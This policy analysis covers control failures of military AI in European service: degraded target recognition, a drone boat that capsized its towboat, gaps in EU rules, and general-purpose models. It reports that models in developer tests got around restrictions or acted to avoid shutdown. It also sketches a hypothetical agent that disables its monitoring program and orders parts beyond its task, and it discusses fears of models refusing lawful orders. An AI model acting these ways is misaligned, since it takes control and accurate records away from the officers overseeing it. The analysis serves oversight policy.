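Rules of engagement that limit escalation work only if the system follows them. It may not if it meets conditions nobody tested it in, if an enemy deceives or hacks it, or if an order to return never reaches it. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, add a different danger because they can pursue aims their users did not set or work around attempts to correct them. Armies have long experience with malfunctions but very little with models that resist correction, and European rules on military AI deal mostly with malfunctions.

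### Failure outside test conditions

In July 2026 the European Parliament heard testimony that the accuracy of recognition software had fallen from about 70% to 30%, and in some cases to 10%, in Ukrainian snow. The first two figures match ones given for other countries in *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The review mentions Ukrainian snow separately, without figures. The testimony may have had another source, but the snow figures are best not cited until that source is identified.

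In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the AI that American forces used early in the invasion was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The forces gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software improved, but long after its deployment in Ukraine it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to the review.

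*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The fix depended on the soldiers noticing the problem, which they could do because they were looking at the images themselves. When a munition searches for targets without a radio link, no one is watching, so the same decline could go unnoticed until the munition hits something.

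A weapon's accuracy can also decline while it stays in the same country. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson describes "algorithmic drift", the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate over time. A weapon that passed its legal review might fail the same tests a year later because the enemy has changed its vehicles.

People do not always do better than AI. In one case Manson reports, human analysts took about 40 seconds to notice a farmer walking into the path of an American strike, which was then called off. When the Maven team ran the same video through its software, the AI detected him in less than a second.

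An enemy can also cause failures on purpose. Maven's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, so a crew might try to make an intact tank look like a wreck. Hacking is worse, because an attacker who takes over a drone can choose its next target. A ministry can test for both by simulating attacks, as the European Defence Agency's white paper suggests, but the tests will cover only the tricks the ministry's engineers think of.

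### An autonomous boat that its towing crew could not stop

On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy test in California, support boats were towing uncrewed boats out of a harbour. The uncrewed boats' engines were in neutral and their autonomy software was switched off. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a passage from Manson's book, describes what happened next.

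One drone boat switched into autonomous mode while it was still under tow. Its software required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects, which presumably included the boat towing it. It sped off, crossed back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. He had no way of taking control of the drone. It then turned back and advanced towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, until another captain steered his vessel between them. A third towboat pulled him out three minutes after the trouble began.

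In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the first report of the accident, a Navy spokesperson attributed it to an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. Manson later reported that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock. *Incident 1561*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, includes software failures among the reported causes. These accounts are compatible, since a design that lets one mistaken message start a boat on a tow rope is also a fault.

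According to Reuters, the programme had another accident in a test weeks later, when one drone boat stalled and a second smashed into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch.

NATO's governability principle calls for a way to disengage a system but does not specify who must have it. The towing accident shows why this matters, because the man in danger could not send the boat commands, though an operator on the dock could. A weapons review would probably not have caught the problem either, because Article 36 covers weapons and methods of warfare, and this was a boat under tow. The eventual fixes were a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of the boat's current mode. Rival manufacturers also began to share safety lessons.

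### Which safeguards European rules require

The AI Act requires four safeguards against malfunctions in high-risk civilian systems, although the EU has postponed many of these duties. Military AI has a partial substitute for most of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | High-risk civilian AI | Military AI in European service |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before sale and after substantial changes | A weapons review, if the system counts as a weapon or method of warfare; additional national rules in some states, such as Germany |
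| Monitoring in service | The supplier must collect and analyse performance data | NATO's principles and the EDA's life-cycle checks, neither of them binding |
| Incident reports | The supplier must report serious incidents to a national authority | No EU-wide duty |
| Means of shutdown | The people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it | NATO's governability principle; otherwise national orders and contracts |

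Parliament's 2021 demand that operators be able to correct or disable military AI would have filled the last row, but it is not binding.

Additional Protocol I comes closest to imposing a legal duty to report incidents. It obliges commanders to report breaches of the law of armed conflict to the competent authorities. This duty does not cover a drone that fails to respond to a return command and crashes in an empty field, because no breach has occurred. Such near misses are the most useful incidents to report, because engineers can fix the fault before it kills anyone.

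International law on AI does not fill the gap either. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU signed in 2024, requires its parties to assess and monitor risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not cover matters of national defence. Its exception for national security is slightly narrower, since governments that rely on it must still respect international law.

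Some lawyers are less pessimistic. In Besliu's *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026), Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify argues that procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems are "de facto mandatory". That is a fair point about individual purchases, since a manufacturer has to make a drone land when it loses its link if the ministry's contract requires it. But contracts differ between countries, and other armies do not learn what went wrong through a contract with one army.

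### Who collects reports of failures

Besliu reports that no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to AI funded by the European Defence Fund after a project ends, whereas the Pentagon has a central office that oversees AI from development to deployment. A Commission spokesperson described the Fund as an instrument for research and development that "does not go further than that".

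Public registers are a poor substitute because they depend largely on what journalists find out. They are also poorly suited to weapons. OECD's *US Military's Project Maven AI Causes Harm and Faces Limitations* (2024), an entry with an AI-generated summary in an online incident monitor, lists the casualties from strikes on Russian forces alongside the software's failure to anticipate events on the battlefield, though only the software's failure is a malfunction. An army needs a register that separates harm the commander intended from unintended harm.

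cep calls for a duty to report AI-related incidents, possibly as part of an EU or NATO standard for military AI. Ministries would object that such reports reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and a public database of the conditions in which a drone's camera fails would indeed be foolish. A confidential exchange between ministries is much easier to defend. The European Defence Agency could host one without new powers if governments agreed to contribute. It could start with accidents in tests, which are less sensitive than failures in combat, and record what the system did, who noticed and how long it took to stop it.

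Ministries would leave failures they found embarrassing out of a voluntary exchange. The exchange would still help small armies, which buy the same drones as larger ones but fly them too rarely to discover unusual faults themselves.

### General-purpose models in armed forces

Armed forces already use general-purpose models, mainly in headquarters. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Manson says that in the war in Iran, language models have sped up the steps that lead to a decision but have not found targets in images themselves. An official told her that these models had made the American targeting process five times faster, according to the review of her book.

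The models are also moving closer to use in weapons. Manson describes a $100 million Pentagon competition in which leading AI companies try to build drone swarms that soldiers control by voice. A misheard order could send a swarm to the wrong village.

Most of the evidence that such models can act contrary to their users' intentions comes from the companies that build them. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's statements, the US District Court for the Northern District of California treats it as undisputed that language models can produce responses that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them". The risk is greater when a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with little or no supervision. In developers' published safety tests, some models also got around restrictions to finish a task or, in staged scenarios, acted to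 avoid being shut down. Staged scenarios show that a model can behave this way, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen in a military headquarters.

In an army, loss of control could begin with a routine task. Suppose a brigade's staff tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of vehicle repairs. A monitoring program slows the agent down, so the agent disables it. The agent then orders parts that the brigade needs for other vehicles. An officer tries to find out why, but the record stops when the agent disabled the program.

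NATO's governability principle formally covers this case, but in practice it depends on staff being able to see what the system is doing and on the system being unable to interfere with its off switch. Those conditions hold for a drone with a faulty camera, but they may not hold for an agent with broad network access unless its designers keep the logs and the means of shutdown outside its permissions.

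The EU already funds automation with this kind of access. EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project under the European Defence Fund, is developing an AI-based system to manage cyber incidents across military networks. Such a system may need authority to isolate computers quickly, and a serious error could cut off the headquarters it was protecting. The Fund's ethics guidance includes no question about systems that resist correction.

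### Whether the AI Act reaches models that armies use

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. They must also protect the models against theft, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. It is uncertain how far these duties apply when the customer is an army.

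On the broad reading, the duties apply to a model whatever it is used for, because Article 2(3) excludes only military "AI systems" and the Act treats a model as a component of a system, not as a system in itself. A company that puts a powerful model on the EU market would therefore have to comply even if all its customers were armed forces. On the narrow reading, the exclusion also covers models made for military purposes. The legislators wanted to leave defence to governments and international law, and letting the Commission demand test results for a model that a company had trained for a defence ministry would defeat that aim.

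| Model | Duties follow the model | Exclusion follows the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model that an army also licenses | Apply | Apply to the commercial model |
| Version that a supplier adapts for armed forces | Apply | Do not apply to the adapted version |
| Model built only for a defence ministry | Apply if the supplier places it on the EU market | Do not apply |

The two readings lead to much the same result for an ordinary commercial model, since also selling it to an army does not make its purpose exclusively military. They differ for adapted versions, which may carry the greatest risk because the supplier may have removed some of the commercial safeguards. The broad reading fits the wording better, but the narrow one fits the reasons for the exclusion. Governments would probably insist on the narrow reading if the Commission asked about a classified model.

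Even on the broad reading, the Act would apply only to the supplier. The army could connect the model to a weapon without telling the Commission, and the supplier can report only incidents it knows about. According to the California court, Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The version of Claude for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and this safeguard cannot block anything.

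The main benefit for armies is therefore indirect. When a European headquarters licenses a commercial model, the maker has already had to look for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. The headquarters must still find out whether the model behaves differently with the data, tools and instructions the headquarters gives it.

### Limits that suppliers set

Suppliers can also restrict what customers do with their models, but the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how weak such limits may be. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to veto military decisions.

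In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August the district court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

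For a commander, loss of control includes a model refusing a lawful order. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a US appeals court found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing military tasks. The majority also worried that "overly constrained" models might shut down during an operation.

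The California court found that Anthropic has no back door into models already deployed in national security systems, and the government no longer argued otherwise. This finding does not rule out changes to a later version before delivery. In its briefs, the government cited a case in which Claude refused some prompts, but the user was a public health agency with the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem.

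Anthropic's limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons were "purely contractual", and the company could not enforce them technically. A customer that broke them would risk losing the contract if the company found out. A limit trained into the model would be harder to evade, but it would also bring back commanders' fear that the model would refuse in the middle of an operation.

European ministries could write their own limits for a model into the contract instead of leaving them to the supplier. They could also test whether the model stays within those limits and decide in advance what happens when it refuses a task. For example, the model could hand the task to an officer with an explanation, so that a refusal does not stop the operation.

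### What dependence on foreign models changes

The Anthropic dispute strengthens ICDS's case for advanced European models. Within weeks, the US government turned against a supplier whose model its own forces were using in classified work. A European army that relied on the same company would have had no say. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also requires an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, which gives American suppliers a commercial reason to drop limits that some European governments might want to keep.

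France has gone furthest to avoid this. Its armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, a French AI company. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* describes it as a three-year deal for uses including staff work and operational decisions. The agreement also covers bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, and the ministry's own AI agency oversees it, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). When the ministry announced its plans for the partnership in 2025, it gave technological sovereignty as the aim and listed robotics and models built into equipment among the research topics.

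A domestic supplier reduces the risk that a foreign government cuts off access to the model or changes the terms. If the ministry runs the model on its own computers, it can also keep a version it has tested and refuse updates. But neither measure makes the model more likely to follow instructions. A French model can misread a snowy forest or disable a monitoring program as easily as an American one, and the ministry may be less inclined to look for such faults in a national champion's model.

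An army can keep control of a model bought from abroad if it can test each new version before it replaces the old one, store the logs where the model cannot change them, and keep operating when someone switches the model off. The last condition is easy to neglect. A headquarters that has cut staff because the model does their work may have too few people left to operate without it, even if the off switch works.
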